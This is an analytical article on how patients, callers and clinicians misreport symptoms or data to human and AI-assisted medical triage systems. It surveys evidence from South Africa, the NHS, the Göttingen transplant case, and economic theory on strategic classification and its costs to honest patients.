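# Adversarial Patients and the Robustness of AI-Assisted Medical Triage

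## How triage works and where false information enters

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, and sometimes by where they should get it. Emergency departments, ambulance services and telephone advice lines use it because, at busy times, more people want care than staff can see, and treating them in order of arrival could leave someone having a heart attack waiting behind people with sprained ankles. Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French army surgeon of the 1790s, was an early advocate of getting care to the badly wounded quickly. Armies then left the wounded where they fell until the fighting stopped, a delay that Larrey put at 24 to 36 hours. His horse-drawn ambulances cut it to about an hour, as Basu (2026) recounts in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*.

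Staff rank patients using information that, in the first minutes, comes in large part from the patient, a relative, a caller or a referring doctor. Some of it is wrong, and people sometimes mislead staff on purpose, to be seen sooner or to be left alone. Software now performs or supports part of the sorting, usually with less chance than a nurse has to see the person talking.

### A triage scale, step by step

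The South African Triage Scale is convenient to learn from because its rules fit on a poster. The Emergency Medicine Society of South Africa (EMSSA) offers it for both hospitals and ambulances. Each colour category has a target time for treatment: red immediately, orange within ten minutes, yellow within an hour and green within four hours.

*The South African Triage Scale* (2012), a training manual from the Department of Health in Cape Town, sets out five steps. The nurse asks why the patient has come while looking for emergency signs. In an adult, these are a blocked airway, a seizure in progress, a burn to the face or airway, cardiac arrest, and a blood glucose below 3 mmol/L. Any one of them makes the patient red, and the nurse takes the patient straight to the resuscitation room without calculating a score. If there are none, the nurse checks two further lists of red flags, which are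 symptoms or signs that by themselves raise the urgency level. Chest pain, acute shortness of breath, coughing blood, an overdose and severe pain are orange. Abdominal pain, persistent vomiting and moderate pain are yellow. The nurse then takes the vital signs and converts them into a score, does any quick extra tests, such as a finger-prick glucose test for a drowsy or diabetic patient, and assigns the colour. A senior nurse or doctor may override it.

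The score adds up points for mobility, respiratory rate, heart rate, systolic blood pressure, temperature, level of consciousness and recent injury. For example, a heart rate between 51 and 100 scores 0, and one above 129 scores 3. A total of 0 to 2 is green, 3 or 4 is yellow, 5 or 6 is orange, and 7 or more is red. The more urgent of the two results, flags or score, decides the colour, so normal vital signs do not lower a flagged patient's priority.

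A 45-year-old man walks in with mild back pain. He breathes 14 times a minute, his pulse is 80, his systolic pressure is 130 and his temperature is 36.8°C. He is alert and uninjured. His score is 0 and he has no red flag, so he is green, with a target of four hours. If he instead tells the nurse that his chest hurts, everything she can measure stays the same and his score is still 0, but chest pain is an orange flag, so his target becomes ten minutes.

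A patient can raise his priority without changing his complaint, because the scale grades pain largely by his own account. Moderate pain is "intense, but bearable", while severe pain is unbearable, the worst he has ever felt. Calling his back pain severe instead of moderate moves him from yellow to orange.

A patient's triage colour can affect their wait more than the targets suggest. *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services* (Pather, Mash and van Hoving, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 senior doctors at 15 public hospitals and health centres that use the scale. One doctor, at a Cape Town district hospital, estimated that orange patients waited two to four hours on average and yellow patients about six, and said that a green patient might well wait 16 hours or more.

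### What rests on the patient's word

The red category depends almost entirely on things staff can see or measure, while a patient's words matter most in orange and yellow. A nurse can see a stab wound or an open fracture and can test for high glucose, but relies mainly on the patient's account for chest pain, abdominal pain and the severity of any pain. Staff can sometimes follow up with a test, such as the immediate electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, that chest pain calls for. It may reveal a heart attack, but a normal result cannot show that the patient has no pain.

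Patients can also influence the score, though less easily. It gives a point for any injury in the past 48 hours, which may rest on the patient's word alone, and its mobility points depend on how the patient arrives at the desk. Patients can also deliberately breathe faster. A patient who leans on a relative (1 point), mentions a fall yesterday (1 point) and breathes 22 times a minute (2 points) has a total of 4 and is yellow. A raised respiratory rate prompts the nurse to measure oxygen in the blood, which provides a partial check. Reporting chest pain still raises a patient's priority more than all three of these combined.

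One remedy for false information would be to ignore what patients say and triage on measurements alone. The terms for triage errors help explain the drawbacks of doing so.

### Counting the errors

Undertriage assigns a patient a lower urgency than the condition warrants, and overtriage assigns a higher one. In a systematic review, *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) report that undertriage can delay the recognition of serious illness and contribute to preventable deaths. Overtriage uses up staff and beds and worsens crowding, so it largely harms other patients. Invented chest pain leads to overtriage, while real chest pain that the patient passes off as heartburn may lead to undertriage.

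Researchers can't measure urgency directly, so they compare triage levels with later outcomes. Kongensgaard, Fløjstrup and colleagues (2022), in *Are 5-level triage systems improved by using a symptom based approach?*, used admission to intensive care within 24 hours, among other outcomes. The counts below come from four Danish emergency departments whose staff triaged on both symptoms and vital signs, and exclude visits with no recorded triage colour. In the Danish system, blue is for minor complaints.

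| Triage level | Intensive care within 24 hours | No intensive care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or orange | 3,993 | 69,484 | 73,477 |
| Yellow, green or blue | 1,044 | 314,327 | 315,371 |
| Total | 5,037 | 383,811 | 388,848 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, here 79% (3,993 of 5,037). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 82% (314,327 of 383,811). The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the condition, here 1.3% (5,037 of 388,848). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases, here about 5% (3,993 of 73,477).

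That last figure looks dreadful beside the other two, but it follows from the base rate. When a condition is rare, even a modest error rate among the many people without it produces more false alarms than there are cases to find. (Nor were all 69,484 overtriaged. Plenty of patients need a doctor quickly and never need intensive care.)

The same arithmetic applies to any test for lying. If a test for invented symptoms had this sensitivity and specificity, and 1.3% of patients were inventing symptoms, about 19 of every 20 people it flagged would be honest. If one patient in five were inventing symptoms, slightly more than half of the flags would be correct. A good sensitivity figure is little help in deciding whether to act on a flag unless staff have some idea of the base rate.

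A triage system that ignored symptoms would be much harder to game, but it would probably miss many more seriously ill patients. A fifth Danish department triaged on vital signs alone, apart from a pain scale for surgical patients. Its specificity was higher, at 96%, but its sensitivity for intensive care was 44%, against 79% in the other four departments. For a group of critical diagnoses that included stroke and acute heart disease, its sensitivity was 9%, against 48%. The fifth department was in a different hospital, with different staff and patients, so ignoring symptoms may not explain all of this very large gap.

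### Three kinds of AI triage

AI triage is triage that software performs or supports. The systems vary a good deal in how much they can check for themselves.

Rule-based questionnaires ask fixed questions, and each answer determines what comes next. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* describes England's NHS 111 online symptom checker as using a rule-based algorithm with predetermined pathways. Such a program can check whether answers are complete and consistent, but it cannot detect a consistent false story because it cannot see the user or take their temperature.

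Newer designs may rely on even fewer answers. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested models that assign a probability to each triage category, using only demographics, the main complaint, risk factors and answers to red-flag questions. At a 5% error margin, the best model could classify about half of users as emergency or non-emergency. This would shorten the questionnaire for honest users, but it would also give dishonest users fewer answers to keep consistent.

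Statistical models learn from past visits which combinations of facts tend to precede a bad outcome. One example is TriageGO, which three US emergency departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. Levin (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, lists its inputs as age, sex, mode of arrival, five vital signs, the chief complaint and active medical problems. The software uses these to estimate the risk of critical care, emergency surgery and hospital admission, and recommends a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation with an explanation and makes the decision. Most of the inputs are measurements or facts that staff can compare with a record, so in principle this design is the best protected of the three against false information, although the chief complaint still depends on what the patient says.

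Reported and measured data can also be hard to tell apart once they are in a database. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), an experiment with emergency records from a Boston hospital, lists the patient's own 0-to-10 pain score under "vital signs", beside blood pressure. The experiment also treats the level that the triage nurse assigned as the correct answer, so if a patient had talked the nurse into a higher level, that level would count as correct. TriageGO is less exposed to this problem because its targets are later clinical events.

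Conversational language models produce triage-like advice from whatever the user types, as *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* describes. They can ask follow-up questions and notice inconsistencies, but they have only the text to go on unless someone connects them to records or instruments. They may also use that text poorly. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models nurse-patient conversations, some simulated and some written by clinicians, and asked for an urgency level at five points in each conversation. The first four utterances, which contain the chief complaint, largely determined the models' answers. Removing them shifted accuracy at every later point, while removing stretches of the later conversation made almost no difference, even though vital signs appeared there.

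Three emergency clinicians who judged 50 of the same conversations tended to wait for more evidence. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference level and 0 is chance, each clinician scored above 0.88, and the best model scored 0.295. The experiment did not include false complaints, and its strongest commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, are no longer the newest. But if a model settles on a level from the opening complaint, a false one should be hard to correct with later facts.

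In many services, a person checks the software's assessment. In secondary triage, a clinician reviews an urgency level that software or non-clinical staff first set. A nurse using TriageGO has the patient in the room, while someone who asks a chatbot at home may get no review.

### Strategic input and honest mistakes

Strategic input is information that someone chooses for its effect on the triage decision and not for its accuracy. It takes three forms:

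- Exaggeration overstates a symptom that is present, as when the man with mild back pain calls it unbearable.
- Fabrication reports a symptom that is absent, such as chest pain he does not have.
- Minimising understates or leaves out a symptom that is present.

Patients who exaggerate or fabricate symptoms are more likely to be overtriaged, while those who minimise them are more likely to be undertriaged. Undertriage can go uncorrected because staff may not reassess the patient. The South African guidelines recommend a second triage after four hours, but Pather and colleagues heard that this almost never happens.

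Patients may play down their symptoms because they dread the hospital or want to go home. They could also do it to be seen sooner. In the US departments that Levin describes, patients at the least urgent levels often go to a fast-track area, while those in the middle typically wait longer, so a patient who knew this might prefer level 4 to level 3.

An intermediary, meaning anyone who supplies information on the patient's behalf, can do all of these things too. A caller can tell the ambulance service that a conscious man has passed out, and a relative can leave out that the patient had been drinking before a fall.

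Honest people also give wrong information. They misremember when the pain began, or mistake indigestion for a heart attack or the reverse. Anxiety can make a sensation feel worse, so a frightened patient who says the pain is the worst ever may be truthfully describing what they feel. Poor wording can make symptoms seem milder than they are. Basu gives the case of a woman who says only that she is "just off", a phrase that matches no red flag. The result may be the same as if she had deliberately played down her symptoms.

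Doctors can rarely observe a patient's intent. The South African doctors believed that some patients fabricate symptoms to be seen sooner, but a doctor sees only a complaint that does not fit the findings. That mismatch is weak evidence of lying, because it is also common among patients who are in danger. In the Danish data, Kongensgaard and colleagues found normal or only slightly abnormal vital signs at triage in more than half of the patients who later had bad outcomes or diagnoses of critical illness.

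Letters from doctors are just as ambiguous. One interviewee in the South African study described general practitioners who refer patients as emergencies for back injuries that are days or weeks old. These practitioners may be helping their patients jump the queue, but the interviewees also suggested that some did not know another route into the public system.

A patient's motive makes no difference to the immediate decision, since the same words produce the same triage colour. It matters a great deal for the remedy, because clearer questions may help a confused patient but won't stop one who has learned which answer works. Unless a patient admits to deceiving, researchers can be sure of intent only when they have instructed volunteers to feign illness or written a false symptom into a test case.

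## What staff, patients and inquiries report about gaming

Triage records rarely show intent, so most of what researchers know about gaming comes from people who have seen it, worried about it or admitted to it. Their accounts help explain how and why people game triage, but are poor evidence of how often it happens.

### Emergency centres in the Western Cape

When Pather and colleagues interviewed their 20 senior doctors in 2022, they first asked why patients came to emergency centres with non-urgent problems. Although the study was not designed to examine lying, the doctors described manipulation as one of the effects on their departments, along with overcrowding, low morale and abuse in the waiting room.

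The doctors said some patients had worked out that complaining of collapse, chest pain, palpitations or shortness of breath could move them from green to yellow or orange. Collapse and palpitations are as hard to check at the desk as chest pain, because a collapse is over by the time the patient arrives and palpitations come and go.

A doctor at a community health centre in Cape Town described patients who arrive lying back in a wheelchair, not talking, then get up and move to a chair as soon as the nurse has triaged them. This behaviour could add points to their triage score for mobility and level of consciousness. It also tends to need a helper to push the wheelchair. Some of these patients may not be faking, since a person too weak to walk in from the street may still manage three steps to a seat.

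Doctors usually noticed the problem in the consultation, when the complaint did not fit the triage level. They generally treated the patient anyway, because that was easier than arguing about urgency. Some interviewees said that negotiating to send a patient elsewhere took a doctor longer than the consultation would have. Most complaints and much of the aggression also came from green patients. Treating the patient makes sense for a doctor with a full waiting room, but it lets the false complaint succeed. Unless somebody corrects the colour, the visit also stays in the hospital's data as a genuine yellow or orange case.

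The doctors said people made non-urgent visits mainly because they could not get care anywhere else. Many clinics opened only from 08:00 to 16:00 on weekdays. Appointments could be four to eight weeks away, and clinics that took walk-in patients sent home those they could not see, to try again the next day. Many patients lost a day's pay if they spent the day at a clinic. Farm workers might reach town only at weekends, when the clinics were shut, and one doctor said these workers knew that calling an ambulance after hours could get them to care. One patient had told staff that a four-hour wait was worth it because a private consultation would cost four days' earnings.

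These are reasons for coming. The researchers interviewed no patients, so we can only infer that the same reasons lead some patients to lie. The inference is plausible, because someone who couldn't get a clinic appointment and expects a very long wait as a green patient has an obvious motive to claim chest pain.

The same doctors were wary of assuming that green patients did not belong there. One recalled a young patient with abdominal cramps whom staff had triaged green. After a long wait, the patient left to see a general practitioner (GP), was brought back to the hospital the same day and was dead on arrival. Abdominal pain is a yellow flag on the scale, so this looks like undertriage, although the doctor did not say how it happened. Interviewees told many stories of green patients who died in the waiting area or after going home. They blamed triage errors partly on nurses who relied too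 much on vital signs and lacked the experience to judge the more subjective flags. Patients can fake those subjective flags, so a nurse who grows suspicious of them risks making this kind of error more often.

### A symptom checker in north-west London

The best-known case involving software is from 2017, and press coverage made it sound more certain than it was. Eight NHS commissioning groups in north-west London, the local bodies that then paid for health care, were considering a symptom checker from the private company Babylon Health. A chatbot in the company's app asked people about their symptoms and could then book them a video consultation with a GP. The commissioners hoped it would reassure people with minor problems and so reduce demand for GPs. HSJ, a magazine for health-service managers, reported that they planned a pilot in about 16 practices.

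A small group of patients tried the symptom checker in six focus groups in September 2017, before any pilot. The commissioners' board then decided not to go ahead. In a board paper dated 25 October, the commissioners wrote that these patients had "effectively manipulated the system in order to secure GP appointments".

HSJ reported this in November. Babylon called the commissioners' paper "factually incorrect and deeply misleading", and said no pilot had taken place and it had signed no agreement for one. HSJ took its article down on the evening of 21 November, published an amended version the next day and amended it again on the 24th. The commissioners accepted that their paper was wrong and rewrote the passage. The new wording appears in Pulse's *Babylon GP appointment app raises fears of patients ‘gaming’ system*. The focus groups had been concerned that people might use the app mainly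 because they believed it would get them to a GP faster, and had commented on "a risk of some people gaming the symptom checker". The board had concluded that the symptom checker was unlikely to reduce demand.

The correction changed the claim from what patients had done to what they thought people might do. A spokesperson for the commissioners went slightly further in The Independent's *GP patients expected to overplay symptoms on NHS chatbot*, saying that some people had indicated they would try to use the app to get an appointment sooner. This is the closest any of the statements comes to an admission, but it is ambiguous because a person can use an app to get a quicker appointment while answering every question truthfully. The newspaper nevertheless opened its story by reporting that patients had admitted they would exaggerate their symptoms, which neither the corrected board paper nor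 the spokesperson's statement supports.

It is unclear what the September testing involved. Babylon told HSJ that it had no assurance that anyone had carried out meaningful user tests. It also said that Imperial College Health Partners, which did much of the assessment work according to the magazine, had no part in any such tests. But in a joint statement printed by Pulse, Babylon, Imperial College Health Partners and a third partner said they had worked closely with patients to assess demand for the app.

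The case is still useful evidence about incentives. The commissioners wanted the app to keep people away from GPs, but people could also use it to reach one, depending on the answers they gave. Members of the public saw the opportunity to game it after only brief contact with the app, though nobody has published a record of any of them doing so.

### Users of NHS 111 Online

England introduced the NHS 111 Online symptom checker in 2018. It uses the same clinical rules as the NHS 111 telephone line, but users work through the questions themselves. Depending on their answers, it gives advice, names a service to contact or arranges for a clinician to call back.

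*Impact of NHS 111 Online on the NHS 111 telephone service* (Turner, Knowles and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest evaluation. The researchers interviewed 16 staff and commissioners and 32 users, and analysed a survey of 3,728 users. Some staff feared that people would manipulate the questions to reach a clinician or get an out-of-hours GP referral. The researchers reasonably called these concerns speculative, because many of the staff knew very little about the online service. Some had learned that it existed only when callers mentioned it or when its call-back requests appeared in their queues.

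Staff described one rule that a dishonest user could exploit. It automatically sent anyone who reported taking three or more types of painkiller to a clinician, because of the risk of an overdose. People with toothache triggered it constantly. Gaming would produce the same pattern, but people with bad toothache do take several painkillers, and staff attributed the excess referrals to an imprecise question. On the telephone, an adviser could ask whether the caller had taken one extra ibuprofen or a whole packet of paracetamol.

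Users' own accounts show opportunities for gaming but little sign of it. One user liked being able to go back to earlier questions, which would also let a person try different answers, but the reason they gave was to have time to think and to check translations. Another persuaded a GP's receptionist to give them an appointment on the spot by saying that the online service had recommended one. A telephone adviser similarly said that the result gave people who completed the online questions before ringing an "excuse" to call. Turner and colleagues suggest that a reputation for excessive caution could attract people who want a justification for going to an emergency department, but they did not observe this.

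Several users sought less care than the service advised. Four who were told to call 999, the emergency number, did not, because they thought their condition was not serious enough. In the survey, about a third of users had not followed the advice, and 26% of these said they had not wanted to waste anyone's time. The response rate was below 1%, and people who volunteer for a health-service survey are probably more conscientious than average, so the survey is poorly suited to detecting gaming.

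One indirect check for gaming is whether an online service increases demand for care. NHS England's *NHS111 Online Evaluation* (2017) reviewed four local pilots that preceded the national service. Staff interviews and an analysis of how cases were distributed suggested that the pilots had not increased local demand. This is only weak evidence against large-scale gaming, because the pilots were short, some had few users, and gaming could change who gets an appointment without changing the number of appointments.

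On the telephone, staff can compare a caller's answers with how the caller sounds. Sampson, Knowles and colleagues analysed the same interviews and survey in *Will online NHS 111 reduce demand for the telephone NHS 111 service?*, so their paper is not independent evidence. They found that people used the online service more speculatively than the telephone, and that staff trusted what users had typed less. One nurse said that when a caller reports very bad chest pain but speaks fluently and isn't gasping, she asks whether they have understood the question. Treating the mismatch as a misunderstanding lets an exaggerating caller back down without embarrassment, but it could also lead a stoical caller to withdraw a true answer.

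### Leaving things out

Staff pay less attention to patients who minimise their symptoms than to those who exaggerate them, perhaps because minimising doesn't disrupt waiting rooms, but patients readily describe doing it. In *How do primary care consultation dynamics affect the timeliness of cancer diagnosis* (2025), Valasaki, Carter and colleagues interviewed 75 patients in England with long-term conditions, most of whom had recently seen a GP about a symptom that could indicate cancer. Before making an appointment, patients asked themselves whether the symptom was serious enough to bother a doctor. One patient with Parkinson's disease held back for fear of making a fuss about something that might be "only my Parkinson's".

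*Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information to Clinicians* (Levy et al., 2018) surveyed two online samples of US adults, about 4,500 people, on whether they had ever withheld any of seven kinds of information from a clinician. In the younger sample, 81% said they had, compared with 61% in the older sample. The most common reasons were not wanting to be lectured and not wanting to hear that their behaviour was harmful.

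The survey shows that it is normal for patients to leave things out and that shame is a common motive. It does not estimate how many people conceal a symptom at triage, or do so to influence the result. None of the seven items was a symptom. They included disagreeing with the clinician's advice, not understanding instructions, eating badly and not taking medicines as prescribed, and the question covered a lifetime of ordinary appointments.

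### Finding the right words

Much of what looks like gaming is people trying to make themselves understood. In *‘Primary care sensitive’ situations that result in an ambulance attendance*, Booker, Shaw and colleagues analysed recordings of 48 calls to 999. A GP on the research team had ridden with ambulance crews for 180 hours and picked out cases that a GP's surgery could probably have handled. Each of these callers had still obtained an ambulance, so the calls are a promising place to find exaggeration.

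The researchers found that callers chose words, grammar and tone of voice to present the call as urgent and convey their worry. One caller was concerned about an 88-year-old father who had been unwell for some time, did not like the look of him and thought he might have pneumonia. When the call-taker asked for symptoms, the caller listed incontinence, confusion, weakness and a chesty cough, then corrected the last to more of a tickly, throaty cough. Someone inflating the story would have left the chesty cough in. Callers also had trouble with questions they were not in a position to answer, and many were ringing on behalf of someone else, which other research links to greater anxiety and a tendency to overestimate urgency. Recordings cannot establish whether any particular caller was sincere, but they show that an emphatic account is not necessarily false.

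Honest patients have to use emphasis because the system rewards it. The 28 GPs and nurses whom Valasaki and colleagues interviewed spoke warmly of patients who arrive with bullet points and a clear chronology. One GP admitted that a red-flag symptom might not register if the patient did not make it sound like one. Valasaki and colleagues argue that online forms favour people who are used to computers and write concisely. One patient described such a form as "just an AI thing" that asked a lot of questions and, depending on the answers, offered an appointment at 11 o'clock that morning. Even honest patients who see this connection between answers and appointments can start thinking about which answers count.

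Wording matters even more in free-text forms. For *Unintended consequences of online consultations* (2021), Turner, Morris and colleagues interviewed 19 patients and 18 staff at English general practices that took requests online. Some patients struggled to explain their problem because they did not know who would read it, and one had thought for quite a while about how to phrase a request. Interviewees complained about extra work and over-cautious software, but the researchers do not report gaming.

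Patients can now have a chatbot write their requests. A patient could ask one to turn a rambling description into a clear paragraph, which would help the people whom the forms disadvantage. The same patient could also ask which symptoms would secure a same-day appointment and have the chatbot include them in the request. In both cases, the practice would receive a fluent, consistent message. It is an open question how many patients do either. The interviews about free-text forms ended in January 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT was released, and the patient with the "AI thing" was answering a program's questions rather than having a program write the answers.

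### When professionals supply the false information

Intermediaries have more power over triage than patients do, because other staff tend to believe them. In the Western Cape, a doctor said that when a GP's letter presented an old back injury as an emergency, the nurse would put the patient in the yellow category, and the age of the injury came out only in the consultation. Nurses themselves sometimes scored a green patient as yellow or even orange, using the same subjective flags that patients used. Pather and colleagues heard that this could happen because the patient was a relative or an acquaintance, had waited a long time, or was getting upset.

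Doctors have admitted to similar behaviour towards insurers. *Physician Manipulation of Reimbursement Rules for Patients* (Wynia et al., 2000) surveyed US doctors about three tactics for getting an insurer to cover care they thought a patient needed: exaggerating the severity of the condition, changing the diagnosis on the bill, and reporting signs or symptoms the patient did not have. Of the 720 who replied, 39% said they had used at least one tactic "sometimes" or more often in the previous year. The true figure among them was probably no lower, since doctors had little reason to confess to something they had not done. However, the survey concerned payment rather than urgency, and the 39% combines inventing symptoms with milder changes to paperwork.

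The German liver-transplant scandal shows that the same thing can happen to laboratory results. In 2012 it emerged that staff at the university hospital in Göttingen had sent false data about their patients to Eurotransplant, the organisation that allocates donor organs in Germany and several neighbouring countries. Livers went largely to the patients with the highest MELD score, which estimates the risk of dying soon without a transplant. The score uses three blood tests: bilirubin, a pigment that a healthy liver clears; the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots; and creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail. The formula is:

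MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin and creatinine are measured in milligrams per decilitre, and the result ranges from 6 to 40. Dialysis cleans the blood when the kidneys cannot, which lowers creatinine artificially. A patient who has had dialysis at least twice in the past week is therefore assigned a creatinine of 4, the highest value the formula allows.

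A patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a normal creatinine of 1 has a score of about 15. If the hospital falsely reports two sessions of dialysis, the creatinine term rises by 9.57 × ln(4), or about 13 points, and the score becomes 28. The patient then ranks above many sicker people, although no one has tampered with a blood sample. False reports of dialysis were among the manipulations at Göttingen.

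Auditors later found serious breaches at other German liver centres. In 2015, a court acquitted the surgeon accused in the Göttingen case, partly because falsifying such data was not a specific offence at the time of the alleged acts. Parliament had made it one before the verdict.

Much of the MELD score's appeal is that it contains nothing a patient could exaggerate. Triage models that rely mainly on measurements and records have the same protection against patients. But a nurse, doctor or hospital that enters the data could still manipulate the result to help a particular patient.

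### How common is it?

A few of these sources give numbers that could be mistaken for rates of gaming. Staff at one Western Cape facility had the impression, not based on a count, that 60% of the patients in the yellow category were really green. That figure would include patients miscategorised because of nurses' favours, GPs' letters, honest mistakes or fear, as well as any who lied.

For *Malingering in the Psychiatric Emergency Department* (2019), Rumschik and Appel had clinicians at a US hospital record how strongly they suspected each patient of malingering, which means feigning or exaggerating illness for practical gain. The clinicians suspected about a third of patients to some degree, and about a fifth strongly or definitely. These figures measure suspicion, not confirmed malingering. They also would not transfer to people with chest pain in a general emergency department, because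 the suspected gains included food and shelter.

Many patients suspected of gaming triage may not be doing so, and clinicians suspect some groups more than others. Some of the clinicians interviewed by Valasaki and colleagues found it hard to trust the symptoms of patients with anxiety or depression, and one GP spoke of "hypochondriacs" who were at the surgery all the time. Patients with mental illness are also diagnosed with cancer later than other people. Patients who lie successfully arouse no suspicion, so they are counted as honest in the figures.

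The same share of suspected patients can be consistent with very different rates of feigning, depending on how often clinicians are wrong. Suppose that clinicians suspect a third of their patients. If they catch 70% of those who are feigning and wrongly suspect 30% of those who are not, the true rate of feigning is about 8%. If they catch 50% of feigners and wrongly suspect 10% of honest patients, it is about 58%. These error rates are invented. Estimating the real rate from clinicians' suspicions would require measuring how well they tell feigned symptoms from real ones, using cases in which the truth is already known.

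## What theory predicts when patients can misreport

Nobody knows how many patients misreport at triage, but economists and computer scientists can work out who would gain from it under a given rule, and what happens when the rule's designer expects it. Although their models greatly simplify how ill people behave, they help identify remedies that sound sensible but backfire.

### A published rule and people who respond to it

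Computer scientists call the problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces it with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could select pupils partly on the number of books at home. Once parents knew this, they could fill an attic with unread books, and the number would no longer be a useful predictor.

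The model is a game in which the designer moves first and publishes a rule, *f*, that accepts or rejects each person. A person whose true details are *x* can present different details, *y*, at a cost *c(x, y)*. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so the person chooses the *y* that gives the highest value of

f(y) − c(x, y)

Let Δ(x) be that choice and h(x) the correct decision for the person's true details. The designer wants the rule to reach the right answer after everyone has adjusted to it, which means maximising the probability, across the whole population, that f(Δ(x)) = h(x).

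People gain 2 units by moving from rejection to acceptance, so they change their details only if doing so takes less than 2 units of effort. In triage, acceptance means a high urgency level. The man with mild back pain can call it unbearable with almost no effort, but most people can't fake a dangerously low blood pressure.

A designer who expects patients to exaggerate can raise the cutoff for urgent care. Suppose patients report a symptom score from 0 to 10, and those with a true score above 5 need urgent care. Suppose also that each point of exaggeration adds a burden, so patients will add just under 2 points at most. A published cutoff of 5 then admits everyone with a true score above 3, while a cutoff of 7 admits only those above 5, the patients who need urgent care. But the higher cutoff turns away a patient who truthfully reports a 6, so it works only if such patients exaggerate.

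Hardt and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm can find a nearly optimal rule from past examples when the costs have a "separable" form. They also show that the problem is computationally intractable for general costs. Separability is a strong assumption because, as *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out, it implies that for any two sets of details, changing at least one into the other must be free. Either a patient with chest pain could pose as one with a broken ankle at no cost, or the reverse. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a designer who does not know the costs, sees only the altered details and learns the right answer afterwards. This setting is closer to triage, where a diagnosis may come hours later or never.

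There is some evidence from outside medicine that anticipating manipulation helps. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) built decision rules that accounted for how hard different behaviours were to manipulate. These rules outperformed standard machine learning rules in a large field experiment in Kenya. However, they used people's observed behaviour, which usually takes more effort to change than an answer on a form.

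### A thousand patients

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients are urgent. A triage rule flags 90 of them, along with 180 of the 900 non-urgent patients, so a third of the flagged patients are urgent. If a tenth of the other 720 non-urgent patients exaggerate their symptoms enough to be flagged, the number of flagged patients rises from 270 to 342, and the urgent share falls to 26%.

The hospital responds with a stricter rule that requires an additional symptom. This rule flags only 80 urgent patients and, if everybody is honest, 120 non-urgent ones. The 72 patients who were already making up answers also falsely report the additional symptom.

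| Rule | Patients' behaviour | Urgent, flagged | Urgent, missed | Non-urgent, flagged | Urgent share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All honest | 90 | 10 | 180 | 33% |
| Original | 72 exaggerate | 90 | 10 | 252 | 26% |
| Stricter | All honest | 80 | 20 | 120 | 40% |
| Stricter | 72 exaggerate | 80 | 20 | 192 | 29% |

If the hospital tested the stricter rule on records from honest patients, it would expect the urgent share to rise from 33% to 40%. In practice, the share rises only from 26% to 29%, and undertriage doubles from 10 patients to 20, because the stricter rule mostly removes people who answered truthfully.

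Exaggeration can also correct a rule's mistakes, which a designer who sees every overstatement as an attack will overlook. If the 10 urgent patients the original rule missed had overstated their symptoms too, the rule would have caught all 100.

### What stricter rules cost honest patients

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure the effect of strict rules on people who deserve to be accepted. They define the social burden of a rule as

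B(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) | y = 1 ]

Here E is the average, *y* = 1 marks the people who truly qualify, and the minimum is over all details *x′* that the rule accepts. The burden is the average cost to a qualified person of getting accepted, and that cost is zero for anyone whose true details already pass.

Under fairly general assumptions about costs, they prove that raising the cutoff to gain accuracy against gaming always increases this burden. Among the cutoffs worth considering, the one that is best for the institution is worst for qualified people. One of their examples is disaster aid, where people in need may find it very hard to change their details, but false claims use up scarce supplies. They recommend a cutoff between the one that ignores gaming and the one that fully counters it. The same reasoning applies to an emergency department.

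Their measure of accuracy treats a false alarm and a missed case as equally bad. In triage, missed cases are worse, and the original rule in the example allowed two false alarms for every urgent patient it found. Raising the cutoff increases the burden however a hospital weighs the two errors, but a hospital that cares more about missed cases has less reason to raise it.

The burden is also unequal. Suppose the same change is κ times as burdensome for one group as for another, and the groups are otherwise identical. The gap between their burdens is then (κ − 1) times the burden on the better-off group. If κ is 2 and a stricter rule raises the better-off group's burden from 1 to 3, the other group's rises from 2 to 6, and the gap grows from 1 to 3.

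The burden on two groups can differ even when gaming is equally hard for both. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores and found that among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. A lender who raised the cutoff to guard against gaming would widen the gap in burden between them. Milli and colleagues also give the example of job applications, where an explicit rule about grammatical errors would hurt qualified non-native speakers. In triage, the patients at risk are those who describe serious illness badly, like the woman who could say only that she was "just off".

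### When words still carry information

A nurse can learn something from patients' reports even if exaggerating carries no penalty. This follows from the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), in which an informed sender makes a statement that the receiver cannot check, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. The sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

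In a simple version, urgency ranges from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The nurse wants to give each patient a priority equal to their urgency, and each patient wants 0.1 more than that. Patients can't credibly report their exact urgency, because if the nurse believed them, everyone would add 0.1. They can credibly make two broad claims, with patients below 0.3 saying "mild" and those above saying "serious". The nurse gives each group its average urgency, which is 0.15 for mild and 0.65 for serious. A patient at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two, and so has no preference. Everyone below 0.3 does better with "mild", and everyone above it does better with "serious".

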